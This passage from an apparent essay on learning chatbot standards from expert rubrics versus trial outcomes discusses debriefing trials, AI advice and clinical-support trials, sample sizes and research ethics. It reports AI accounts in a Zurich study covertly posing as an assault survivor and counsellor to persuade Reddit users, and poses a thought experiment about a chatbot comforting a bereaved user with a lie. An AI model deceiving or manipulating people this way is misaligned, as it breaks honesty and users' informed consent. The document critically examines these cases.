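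The asthma rule was also easy to catch because it contradicted something every doctor knew. If a psychiatrist already believed that crisis numbers make people feel dismissed, a finding that these numbers lead to more crises would not seem absurd, and the psychiatrist might take the 7.0 percent as confirmation.

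## What randomised trials can and cannot settle

A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance, which removes the confounding that makes past conversations hard to learn from. A company could send reply A (the crisis number) to a random half of the users who write that they see no point, and reply B (the direct question) to the rest. If one group had clearly fewer crises, the difference in replies would be the most likely reason. Such trials have overturned standards that professionals had followed for years, but they need a great many participants when the outcome is rare.

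### A professional standard that failed its trials

From the mid-1980s, counsellors increasingly offered people a single session of psychological debriefing soon after a traumatic event. The counsellor went over what had happened and what the person had thought and felt, explained that strong reactions are normal, and discussed what to do next. The aim was to reduce distress and prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people keep reliving the event, for example in flashbacks and nightmares. *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) reports that the method began with soldiers after combat and spread to crash victims, train drivers, jurors and schoolchildren. Some British police forces and some banks in Britain and Australia made it compulsory.

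Debriefing was based on an old idea in psychology that talking about a trauma heals and avoiding it does harm. It also seemed to work, because most people improve in the months after a trauma with or without treatment. In *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, a later meta-analysis of debriefing after traumatic events at work, studies that only measured people before and after debriefing showed very large improvements. The final analysis excluded these studies because they could not separate the effect of debriefing from natural recovery.

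Researchers in Oxford randomly assigned 106 people in hospital after road accidents to a one-hour debriefing or to none. After four months, the debriefing had not helped. Three years later the researchers reassessed 61 of the patients, and reported in *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* that the debriefed group had more psychiatric symptoms, more pain and more trouble with everyday life. The patients most distressed at the start recovered if they were not debriefed, but still had symptoms if they were. However, only about 17 of the 61 were in this group, and those who were debriefed had worse injuries. When the researchers adjusted for the injuries, the difference became borderline in some analyses but did not disappear.

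Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997), in *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, randomly assigned 133 people with burns to receive debriefing or not. Thirteen months later, 26 percent of the debriefed group had PTSD, compared with 9 percent of the others. But the debriefed group happened to have worse burns and more initial distress, so debriefing may explain only part of the gap. Randomisation makes groups similar on average, but in a trial this small they can still differ a good deal.

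Rose and colleagues reviewed 15 trials for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, and could combine the results of nine. One to four months after the trauma, debriefed people had PTSD symptoms 0.11 standard deviations worse than people who were not debriefed. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.10 better to 0.32 worse. After 6 to 13 months, their symptoms were 0.26 standard deviations worse, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.50. Their odds of having PTSD after about a year were 2.5 times as high, but this figure comes from the burns trial alone. Rose and colleagues concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop.

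The evidence that debriefing does no good is stronger than the evidence that it does harm, which comes mainly from two small trials. Later research supports this. In *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma*, a trial with 236 adults, debriefing made no difference overall, but people who were very tense and on edge beforehand had more symptoms six weeks after an emotional debriefing. The meta-analysis of work-related trauma found no consistent benefit, although four of its controlled studies found a benefit and one found harm. *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress*, an overview from 2026, reports that reviews have found no preventive effect. Rose and colleagues could not say whether debriefing works for groups or after mass disasters.

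These trials do not count against reply B, because asking someone about suicide is different from leading them back through a car crash. But they show that professionals can adopt a humane and plausible standard that does not work. A rubric for trauma counsellors written in 1990 would probably have given points for getting the person to describe the event. Experts might have applied it consistently, and a chatbot trained on it would have debriefed everyone. Client satisfaction would not have exposed the mistake either, and Rose and colleagues warn against treating it as a substitute for evidence.

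### A trial of everyday advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested what happens after people take their own problems to a general-purpose chatbot. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of the British population. Each person chose to discuss health, careers or relationships, talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and answered questions before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later.

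The researchers randomly assigned people to nine conditions. In eight of them, the chatbot discussed a problem within the chosen topic. These eight covered every combination of whether its instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific actions or general advice, and whether they included personal information about the user. In the ninth condition, people chatted about a hobby or interest. This design let the researchers test all three instructions at once, comparing about 1,000 people with about 1,000 others for each.

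To protect participants, the researchers also built a filter for harmful advice. Clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors wrote rubrics and rated about 6,700 examples from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful). They often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.11 and 0.35, depending on the topic. The researchers excluded the least consistent raters and the most disputed examples, then trained a small language model on the remaining 6,274. The model told safe replies from harmful ones with 96 percent accuracy, but that figure is inflated because the researchers had already removed many of the examples the experts disagreed on.

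The filter checked each message during the conversations and had the chatbot rewrite any it flagged. The researchers later read the flagged messages and judged that 0.09 percent of all the chatbot's messages might have contained harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 people, or about 1 percent, would have seen at least one of these messages.

At the follow-up, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of those who had talked about hobbies. Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62 percent did. Giving the chatbot personal information raised the rate for personal problems from 73.6 to 77.7 percent.

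The advice did not leave people better off than a chat about hobbies did. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score, and the table gives the differences between the groups in how much that score changed.

| Comparison | Straight after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice compared with a hobby chat | −0.09 | −0.02, which could be due to chance |
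| Among people given personal advice, those who followed it compared with those who did not | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| Among people who chatted about hobbies, those who followed the chatbot's suggestions compared with those who did not | +0.13 | +0.17 |

In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people given personal advice and people given suggestions about their hobbies ended up the same overall. In both groups, those who followed what they were told did better, and the difference was at least as large in the hobby group. Without that group, the researchers might have concluded that the personal advice worked. They think people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Participants may also have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Nobody randomised who followed the advice, so the trial doesn't show whether following it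 helped.

An uncontrolled study could also have made the chatbot's advice look harmful. In each condition, including the one in which people talked about hobbies, about 6 to 8 percent of people had symptoms of depression or anxiety that became clearly worse or crossed a clinical threshold.

The safety instruction is the closest thing in the trial to a test of a behavioural standard. It drew on established methods such as cognitive behavioural therapy, so experts might have expected it to help. Luettgau and colleagues found no detectable effect on how often the chatbot produced harmful advice, whether people followed its advice, or how they felt later. But GPT-4o rarely gave harmful advice even without the instruction, and the filter removed what there was, which left little for the instruction to improve. The result applies to one conversation about an everyday problem and might be different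 for people in crisis or over months of use.

### Choosing what to compare with

Other trials have found that chatbots improve people's well-being, partly because these trials used different comparisons. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, studied 254 adults who had been through a breakup. About half had one conversation with a chatbot that questioned their beliefs about the breakup, such as "I was abandoned because I am not enough". The others only filled in surveys. A week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 points in the survey group. After a month, it had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points, so the gap had narrowed from about 5.6 points to 2.6, mainly because the survey group had kept improving.

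In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave some of 486 American students a well-being app with a chatbot for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. The students with the app became less lonely and had more positive feelings than the others, but the app had no clear effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and another owns shares in it.

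In both trials, people in the comparison group knew they were not getting the chatbot, so some of the benefit could have come from expecting to feel better or from having any friendly conversation. Luettgau and colleagues reduced this problem by giving everyone a chatbot. Their participants were also mostly not in acute distress, and GPT-4o was not designed for a particular problem, so the three trials do not contradict one another.

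A company choosing between two replies needs to compare them directly. It has to send something, so a trial comparing a reply with no conversation would not help it choose. Both replies might do better than no conversation, and one might still lead to many more crises than the other.

### Better expert grades, similar results

Trials can also check whether replies or decisions that experts rate highly lead to better results. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, by Andrew Bean and colleagues, describes one such trial, which the University of Oxford has summarised. Nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios that doctors had written, including one about a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. They had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to an emergency department. One group used a language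 model, and the other used whatever they normally would, for example an internet search.

The models did well on medical tests by themselves, but the people using them made no better decisions than the other group. The users often did not know what information to give, and the models mixed good advice with bad. A developer who had only graded the models' medical knowledge would have missed this. However, nobody in the trial was ill, and the doctors who wrote the scenarios determined which decisions were right, so the trial did not test whether using a model improves people's health.

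Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, followed real patients. Clinicians there used AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that reads the notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

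A later randomised trial in the same network published its results in June 2026. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and analysed 9,347 of their patients. An expert panel that did not know who had used the tool rated 2,000 of the visits. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and those of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the group without it.

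After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced failures by about 5 per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. The adjustment reversed the direction of the raw difference, probably because the trial randomised clinicians rather than individual patients, and the groups saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics. At the largest clinic, the AI group had 1,088 patients and the other group had 401.

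These results may mean that the experts rewarded things that make little difference to patients, or that they were right about what matters but the effect was too small for the trial to detect. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, favours the second explanation in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, because many people who visit a clinic have conditions that clear up by themselves.

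Some arithmetic supports Denniston. The figures from Korom and colleagues imply that, by the reviewers' standards, somewhat more than half of the visits without the tool contained a treatment error, and that the tool prevented an error in about one in 14 visits. If an error doubled the risk that treatment would fail, and 2.0 percent of treatments failed without the tool, about 1.9 percent would fail with it. The experts would then be right that the errors were serious, but a trial would need about 350,000 patients in each group to detect the difference. A trial with 9,347 patients was therefore too small to distinguish between the two explanations, though this calculation doesn't prove that the errors matter.

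Clinicians also ignored some of the advice. The expert panel examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged about 92 percent of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed it in 19.5 percent of these cases and partly followed it in 57.3 percent. A standard for the tool's advice could therefore be sound even if the clinics got little benefit from the tool.

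In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. Task completion is more direct evidence than an expert's opinion of the model's advice, but a trial of this size can reliably detect only a large effect. If the two groups were equal in size and half of the unaided novices succeeded at a task, about 72 percent of those with AI help would have to succeed for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

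### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually plan for 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. They also usually accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none. With these conventions, if p₁ and p₂ are the rates of the outcome in two equal groups, a trial needs approximately:

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

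The top of the fraction measures how much the outcome varies by chance, and the bottom is the square of the difference. Halving the difference therefore roughly quadruples the number of people needed. In the invented example of 10,000 conversations, 2.8 percent of users would have a crisis if everyone received reply A and 3.5 percent if everyone received reply B. The table applies the formula to that example and to some of the results above.

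| Outcome | Rates to tell apart | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| PTSD after burns, as in Bisson and colleagues | 26% and 9% | About 75 |
| Following the chatbot's advice, as in Luettgau and colleagues | 75.6% and 59.5% | About 130 |
| A crisis within 30 days, in the invented example | 3.5% and 2.8% | About 9,800 |
| Not feeling better after a clinic visit, as in Korom and colleagues | 4.3% and 3.8% | About 24,000 |
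| A rarer crisis | 1 in 1,000 and 0.8 in 1,000 | About 350,000 |

The better reply prevents a fifth of crises in both the invented example and the last row, but the last row needs about 36 times as many people, only because crises are rarer there. Agweyu and colleagues had the same problem. Hospital admissions and deaths would have been the most meaningful outcomes, but only 31 of their 9,347 patients were admitted or died. According to simulations they cite, detecting a modest difference would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

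A large AI company could find 700,000 users more easily than a clinic could find 100,000 patients, but finding out what happened to them is harder. With 9,800 people per group, the company should expect about 343 crises after reply B and 274 after reply A, a difference of 69, or 0.7 percent of a group. That difference would disappear from the data if the company lost touch with 69 more of the people who had a crisis after reply B than after reply A. Luettgau and colleagues lost about 5 percent of their participants between sessions despite paying people to return, and Menzel and colleagues lost a third within a week. Randomisation does not protect a trial against uneven losses, because they happen after users have received the replies.

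The company might also want to know whether reply A works better for some users than for others, as the road accident trial suggested for debriefing. If it split users into two equal halves and wanted to detect a difference in effect between them as large as the average effect, it would need about four times as many people, or roughly 39,000 per group in the invented example. If it compared many kinds of user without planning for this, some differences would appear by chance. A trial large enough to show that a reply is better on average may therefore be too small to show which users it harms.

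### When no harm has occurred

A company may also want to show that a reply never does serious harm. Suppose n people receive the reply and none of them comes to harm. If the true risk for each person is p, the probability of seeing no harm in n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

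Agweyu and colleagues had 4,693 patients in their AI group, and independent reviewers attributed none of the serious adverse events to the tool. By the rule of three, the tool could still cause a serious event in up to about 1 in 1,600 patients. The researchers warn that finding no difference between the groups does not show the tool is as safe as ordinary care.

To be confident that the risk is below 1 in 100,000, a company would need to observe about 300,000 users without a single case of harm. Even then, a risk just below that level could harm almost 10,000 people if a billion received the reply. The company would also have to recognise harm when it occurred. Reviewers can examine a hospital admission and judge whether a prescription caused it, but they can rarely trace a suicide attempt to one message sent three weeks earlier.

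Trials also often leave out the people most likely to come to harm. For ethical and safety reasons, Luettgau and colleagues studied a single structured conversation in the general population rather than use by people in crisis. The debriefing trials excluded people with a known psychiatric disorder, and the Nairobi trial excluded patients who needed emergency care. These precautions are reasonable, but they mean a developer cannot assume the results apply to someone who is thinking about suicide.

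### When the model changes before the results arrive

Debriefing changed little between the 1980s, when counsellors adopted it, and the late 1990s, when the main trials appeared, so counsellors could apply the results directly. A chatbot may change several times during a trial, and the results may not apply directly to the current version. Luettgau and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024 on people they recruited in July 2025, and published the results that November. The trial by Agweyu and colleagues ended in July 2025, and its results appeared almost a year later. They describe their findings as "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability", and Hong and colleagues put the date of the models in their title.

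How much this matters depends on what the researchers tested. If a trial found that asking directly about suicide led to fewer crises, the result might hold for another model, because the people answering would be much the same. A finding that one version of a model did no harm is less likely to hold for the next version, which may write differently or follow the same instruction more literally. The company could repeat the trial for every version, but a trial with 30 days of follow-up can't finish sooner than that after the last person joins. If the company measured something quicker, such as mood after an hour, it would be relying on a proxy again.

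Trials can test only some parts of a standard, so a developer has to decide which parts are uncertain and important enough to test. A rubric with 30 items involves 30 decisions about what earns points, and more about how many points each item is worth. Luettgau and colleagues showed that researchers can test three instructions in the time it takes to test one, but they could not have tested every sentence of those instructions.

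### Learning from crashes

By contrast, makers of driverless cars can learn a great deal from outcomes without a randomised trial. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This comparison is possible because crashes are common enough to count over that distance, happen at a definite time and place, and leave evidence. People also drive on the same kinds of road, so Waymo can compare its crash rate with theirs. Nobody assigned journeys at random, so the result still depends on how well the company matched its cars' driving to the human driving. But a difference of 82 percent leaves more room for error than the 20 percent difference between reply A and reply B in the invented example. A chatbot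 company usually doesn't learn that a user had a crisis, and it has no equivalent figure for people who brought the same problem to someone else.

Despite this evidence, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 because several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The low average crash rate was a poor guide to what the cars would do in these unusual situations, and the state did not wait for enough injuries to measure the risk.

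## The ethics of learning standards from people's outcomes

A company may be able to learn from outcomes which reply is better and still have no right to collect them.

### Waiting for people to be harmed

A company can fit a standard to an outcome only after the outcome has happened often enough to measure. If the outcome is a suicide attempt, users must be gravely harmed before the company can write the standard. It is wrong to let people be gravely harmed to get information, so the company should rely on experts instead.

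But crises still happen when developers rely on experts, and nobody counts them. In the invented example, 2.8 percent of users have a crisis after reply A (the crisis number) and 3.5 percent after reply B (the direct question), and a trial needs about 9,800 people per group. The table shows what would happen to the same 19,600 users under three policies.

| Policy | Expected crises | What the company learns |
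|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives reply B | 686 | Nothing about reply A |
| Chance decides who receives which reply | 617 | Probably that reply A is better |
| Everyone receives reply A | 549 | Nothing about reply B |

Skipping the trial spares about 69 people a crisis if the experts choose reply A, but leads to about 69 more crises if they choose reply B. In the second case, the company also goes on using the worse reply, which would mean 7,000 more crises over the next million such users. A company that can't tell whether the experts chose the better reply has a strong reason to run the trial, provided it stops once the difference is clear, as the researchers did with the heart drugs.

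The objection still holds when someone already has good reason to expect harm. For example, a company doesn't need outcome data to decide whether a chatbot should tell a suicidal user how many tablets are lethal.

### Randomising people in distress

A company may have no right to randomly assign people to different versions of its chatbot if it has duties to them like those doctors have to patients. Doctors owe each patient the best treatment they know of, so a doctor who thinks one treatment in a trial is better seems to fail the patients who get the other. Patients must also agree to take part, and someone thinking about suicide is in a poor position to give informed consent.

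Equipoise, or real uncertainty about which treatment is better, would remove the conflict between running a trial and the duty to each patient. But in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Freedman (1987) pointed out that equipoise is usually understood to mean that the investigator has no preference at any point in the trial, which makes a trial almost impossible to start or finish. A psychiatrist who began to lean towards reply B after a hundred cases would have to stop the trial. Freedman proposed that the uncertainty should exist in the expert community, not necessarily in the individual investigator (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Health Journalism Glossary*). *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) traces the stricter version to Charles Fried and describes Freedman's as honest disagreement among expert practitioners.

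On Freedman's version, the disagreement among clinicians that makes rubrics unreliable also helps to justify a trial, but only if they disagree about what the replies do. If one psychiatrist prefers reply A because it prevents crises and another prefers reply B because it respects the user's wish to talk, they may agree about the effects of both replies, and a trial would not resolve their dispute.

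Equipoise doesn't replace consent. A consent form during the conversation could drive the user away or change how the reply affects them. The company could ask people in advance, when they are calm, but the results would apply only to the kind of person who agrees. Luettgau and colleagues could get consent because they recruited people for a study. They told participants that the advice came from a language model, warned them to treat it with caution, and gave them details of mental health support after each session. They did not experimentally vary how serious people's problems were, which they say would have been ethically very challenging.

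Emergency medicine has a similar problem, because an unconscious patient can't consent. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, a review of public attitudes, reports that about half of Americans surveyed did not support such research in general, although more said they would take part themselves. Vogt, Heck and colleagues write in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* that ethics boards often waive consent for low-risk trials that would otherwise be impracticable. A company could argue that its trial is low-risk because clinicians already recommend both replies, so randomising between them adds little to the user's existing risk. That is a reasonable argument to put to an independent board, but the company has too much interest in the answer to decide it alone.

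### Following people after the conversation

To count crises, a company has to contact users later or match their chats with health records. Someone may have written to a chatbot because nobody would find out. Matching would create a file that links the person's name to what they wrote about suicide and to their hospital visits. A thief could steal it, or a court could demand it. Even if the file stayed safe, people who knew about it might stop writing and lose whatever help the chatbot gave them.

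A randomised trial makes consent harder to obtain, but it makes privacy easier to protect because it needs very little information. To compare two replies, the company needs only the number of people who received each reply and the number in each group who had a crisis. An independent body could match names with records and return only these totals, so the company would never see the hospital records and the hospitals would never see the chats. A company that learned from ordinary logs would need much more information, because it would have to adjust for everything that influenced which reply each user got.

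The independent body would still have to know who the users were, and some would refuse to take part. People who feared that a record of their thoughts could threaten their job or custody of their children would be among the most likely to refuse, so the trial would provide the least evidence about them.

### A good average can hide harm

Suppose a chatbot starts encouraging distressed users to tell a family member how they feel. For nine users in ten, this lowers the risk of a crisis from 3 to 2 percent. For the tenth, who lives with an abusive relative, it raises the risk from 3 to 6 percent. Among 100,000 users, crises fall from 3,000 to 2,400, so a developer who looked only at the total would adopt the new reply. But the reply causes 300 more crises among users living with an abusive relative, and they have a valid complaint even though it prevents 900 among everyone else.

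Expert standards can cause the same harm without anyone noticing. Clinicians whose patients mostly have supportive families might well recommend the same reply. Outcome data could at least reveal the harm, and the developer could then have the chatbot ask whether the user is safe at home. But detecting the harm requires a larger trial and someone who thinks to check the outcomes of people with abusive relatives. The company must also know who those users are, which raises the privacy problem again. Experts can help by suggesting which groups to check. If the chatbot can't tell the two groups apart, someone must decide whether preventing 900 crises justifies causing 300, a moral judgment that can't be derived from the data.

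Randomisation can also seem unfair in itself, because it treats people with equal claims differently. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* describes trials in Kenya and South Africa in which some people who received no money resented being left out. This objection is weaker in an AI trial where everyone gets a reply and nobody knows which reply is better.

### Three disputed experiments

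In *Research at Facebook*, Schroepfer (2014) explains that Facebook's best-known experiment was meant to check whether seeing friends' positive posts made people feel worse, as earlier studies had suggested. For a week in January 2012, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two researchers at Cornell University changed the news feeds of 689,003 people. Some saw fewer posts containing positive words and others saw fewer containing negative words, while control groups had posts hidden at random. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect.

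The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell's review board did not review the experiment, because Facebook had conducted it and Cornell's Jeffrey Hancock had seen only the results, according to *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*. After the study's publication in 2014 caused an outcry, the journal's editor, Verma (2014), accepted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the American rules for research on people, but worried that it had not fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. The study protected privacy fairly well, because software counted the words and no researcher read the posts. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* reports that the outrage was mainly about consent and the lack of meaningful outside review.

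Facebook said it should have considered methods other than an experiment. It introduced guidelines requiring extra review for research on deeply personal subjects such as emotions, and set up an internal panel. EPIC (2014), a privacy group that had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, thought the guidelines were an improvement but still had doubts about advertising companies testing people. A commentator writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2014) asked whether the panel's members had any training in research ethics. Some observers think companies continued such experiments but stopped publishing them, so the criticism may also have made companies more secretive.

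The case of Koko, a non-profit service where people ask one another for emotional support, is closer to the late-night message. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had helped write about 30,000 messages to about 4,000 people. In *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*, he reported that recipients rated these messages significantly higher than messages people wrote alone, and that response times halved. Helpers could edit, send or reject each draft, so the ratings may partly reflect their choices. *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023) reports that Morris had no official data to share, and that the benefit disappeared once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages.

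Recipients had seen a note that each message was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". Morris told Gizmodo Australia that Koko had explained this when people joined. Critics replied that a brief note is not informed consent, especially when people are seeking help. The medical ethicist Art Caplan called the experiment a way to set back the use of AI in mental health, according to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*. Morris told Gizmodo that Koko had already ended the experiment after a few days because it "felt kind of sterile". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, lists Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) under a heading that accuses the company of misleading research participants.

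Researchers at the University of Zurich went further and concealed the AI altogether. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, reports that each post received one of three kinds of reply at random. The first kind used only the post. The second also used the writer's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The third imitated comments that had changed people's minds before. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content. The personalised replies changed the writer's mind 18 percent of the time and the replies that used only the post 17 percent, so profiling the writers added almost nothing. The imitations changed the writer's mind 9 percent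 of the time, and people's comments 3 percent.

The bots posed as a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, among others, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. iAfrica reports that the researchers' instructions falsely told the AI that users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had approved the study. According to a spokesperson in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers*, the committee had also warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding. After the moderators revealed the experiment, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using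 AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The team decided not to publish. The bioethicist Samia Hurst argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people who take part in research provide a service, so researchers must inform them even of low risks.

### An untested standard is also an experiment

Relying on experts raises some of the same ethical problems as experimenting, although these cases make it look cautious and experimenting look reckless. A company that gives everyone reply B because its experts prefer it is exposing people to a reply whose effects nobody knows, and it has not asked for their consent. Without a comparison group, it will not find out if the experts were wrong, as they were about debriefing. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer,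 Heck and colleagues, 2019) describes the world outside experiments as often "just the A condition of an A/B test that was never conducted".

Companies also already compare versions of their products by testing them on users. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media platforms don't ask users for consent to such tests and rarely tell them. OpenAI compared ratings and usage before it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Measuring what people click seems to need at least as much justification as measuring whether they come to harm.

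The argument is strongest when experts know nothing about which reply is better. If they instead pick the better one 60 percent of the time, giving all 19,600 users the experts' choice would lead to about 604 crises on average, about 14 fewer than in the trial. Without the trial, though, later users would face a 40 percent chance of 7,000 extra crises per million. The trial therefore seems worthwhile overall, but the users it puts at risk aren't the ones who benefit, so consent and outside review still matter.

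The argument also holds only if both options would be acceptable on their own. Hiding friends' good news or posing as an assault survivor would be objectionable even if nobody measured the results. The three disputed experiments are therefore a poor guide to judging a trial that compares two replies clinicians already recommend.

### Whether people object to experiments themselves

Meyer and colleagues tested how people judge such trials in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one study, a hospital director wanted to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety steps. Different participants read that the director printed the steps on doctors' badges, put them on posters, or randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.9 on average, the posters 4.4 and the experiment 2.7.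 Healthcare professionals responded similarly.

In four of the studies, the researchers sorted people's explanations. Of those who read about an experiment, 18 percent complained that nobody had asked or told the patients, compared with less than 1 percent of those who read about a single policy. None of the descriptions mentioned consent. Nearly 10 percent of participants thought that experts already knew, or should know, what works.

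Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. If 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and another 30 percent can't eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30 percent, but an experiment that assigns people to one or the other is unacceptable to 60 percent, even if none of them dislike experiments. Participants in the original studies had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues used new data to estimate how the same person would rate both policies. In seven of the nine scenarios, the experiment scored about the same as people's less preferred policy, at 3.48 against 3.44. The researchers also thought the hospital scenario made an unfair comparison, because only the description of the experiment revealed that the director could have used both reminders and had chosen not to.

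Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) addressed the statistical point in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* by having 1,955 people rate all the options. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. But while 44 percent ranked the experiment worst, 37 percent ranked it best.

Experiment aversion does not appear in every setting. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, describes seven further studies with 5,200 people. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, the researchers found the aversion only when they exactly repeated an earlier study, and not when they changed the wording, the countries and the ways of responding. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*,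 object that the studies changed too many things at once to show which mattered, and that some of the new measures did show aversion.

Between August 2020 and February 2021, Vogt and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 other people. Depending on the scenario, 28 to 57 percent rated the experiment below both policies, while 6 to 35 percent rated it above both. Aversion was weakest for trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because people could see that nobody yet knew the answer. The aversion therefore seems real but far from universal, and a company might reduce it by admitting its uncertainty. Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking them to help find out.

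The objectors may still be right to want consent. They would be consistent if they also demanded it for untested policies, and Meyer and colleagues accept that this is often reasonable.

### A comforting lie that works

A thought experiment can set aside the practical difficulties. Suppose a user's brother phoned one evening, the user didn't pick up, and the brother killed himself that night. Months later the user asks a chatbot whether answering would have made a difference. It might have, and nobody can know. One version of the chatbot explains this gently. Another falsely claims research has proved that a single call never makes a difference. In a large trial, users who hear the lie are in a better mood for a year than those told the truth. Everyone answers the follow-up, and no group does worse.

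A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, would first ask whether mood is the only result that matters. A user who believes the lie might ignore the next call from a friend in trouble. If people discovered that chatbots lie to comfort them, they might also stop believing true reassurance. Some consequentialists also count knowing the truth as part of a good life, whatever its effect on mood. But if the lie still had the best results overall, a consequentialist would have to recommend it.

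People who treat honesty as a constraint think the chatbot must not lie to the user even to bring about a better result, so a trial with ten times as many people would not change their view. Some of them would allow a lie to save a life, but not to improve someone's mood. People who hold this view could still use trials to find out which of several truthful replies gives the most comfort.

A defender of autonomy would object that the lie takes away the user's chance to decide how to live with what happened. This objection often leads to the same answer as the constraint on honesty, but not always. If the user had asked in advance for comfort even if it required a lie, a defender of autonomy might allow the lie, while a strict defender of honesty would not. A survey could measure how many people would want such comfort, but not whether this user had asked for it.

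The trial can't settle the standard for any of the three. Even the consequentialist needs a reason from outside the trial for choosing mood as the measure. The three would more easily agree on a trial comparing reply A with reply B, because both replies can be truthful and leave the user free to decide what to do.

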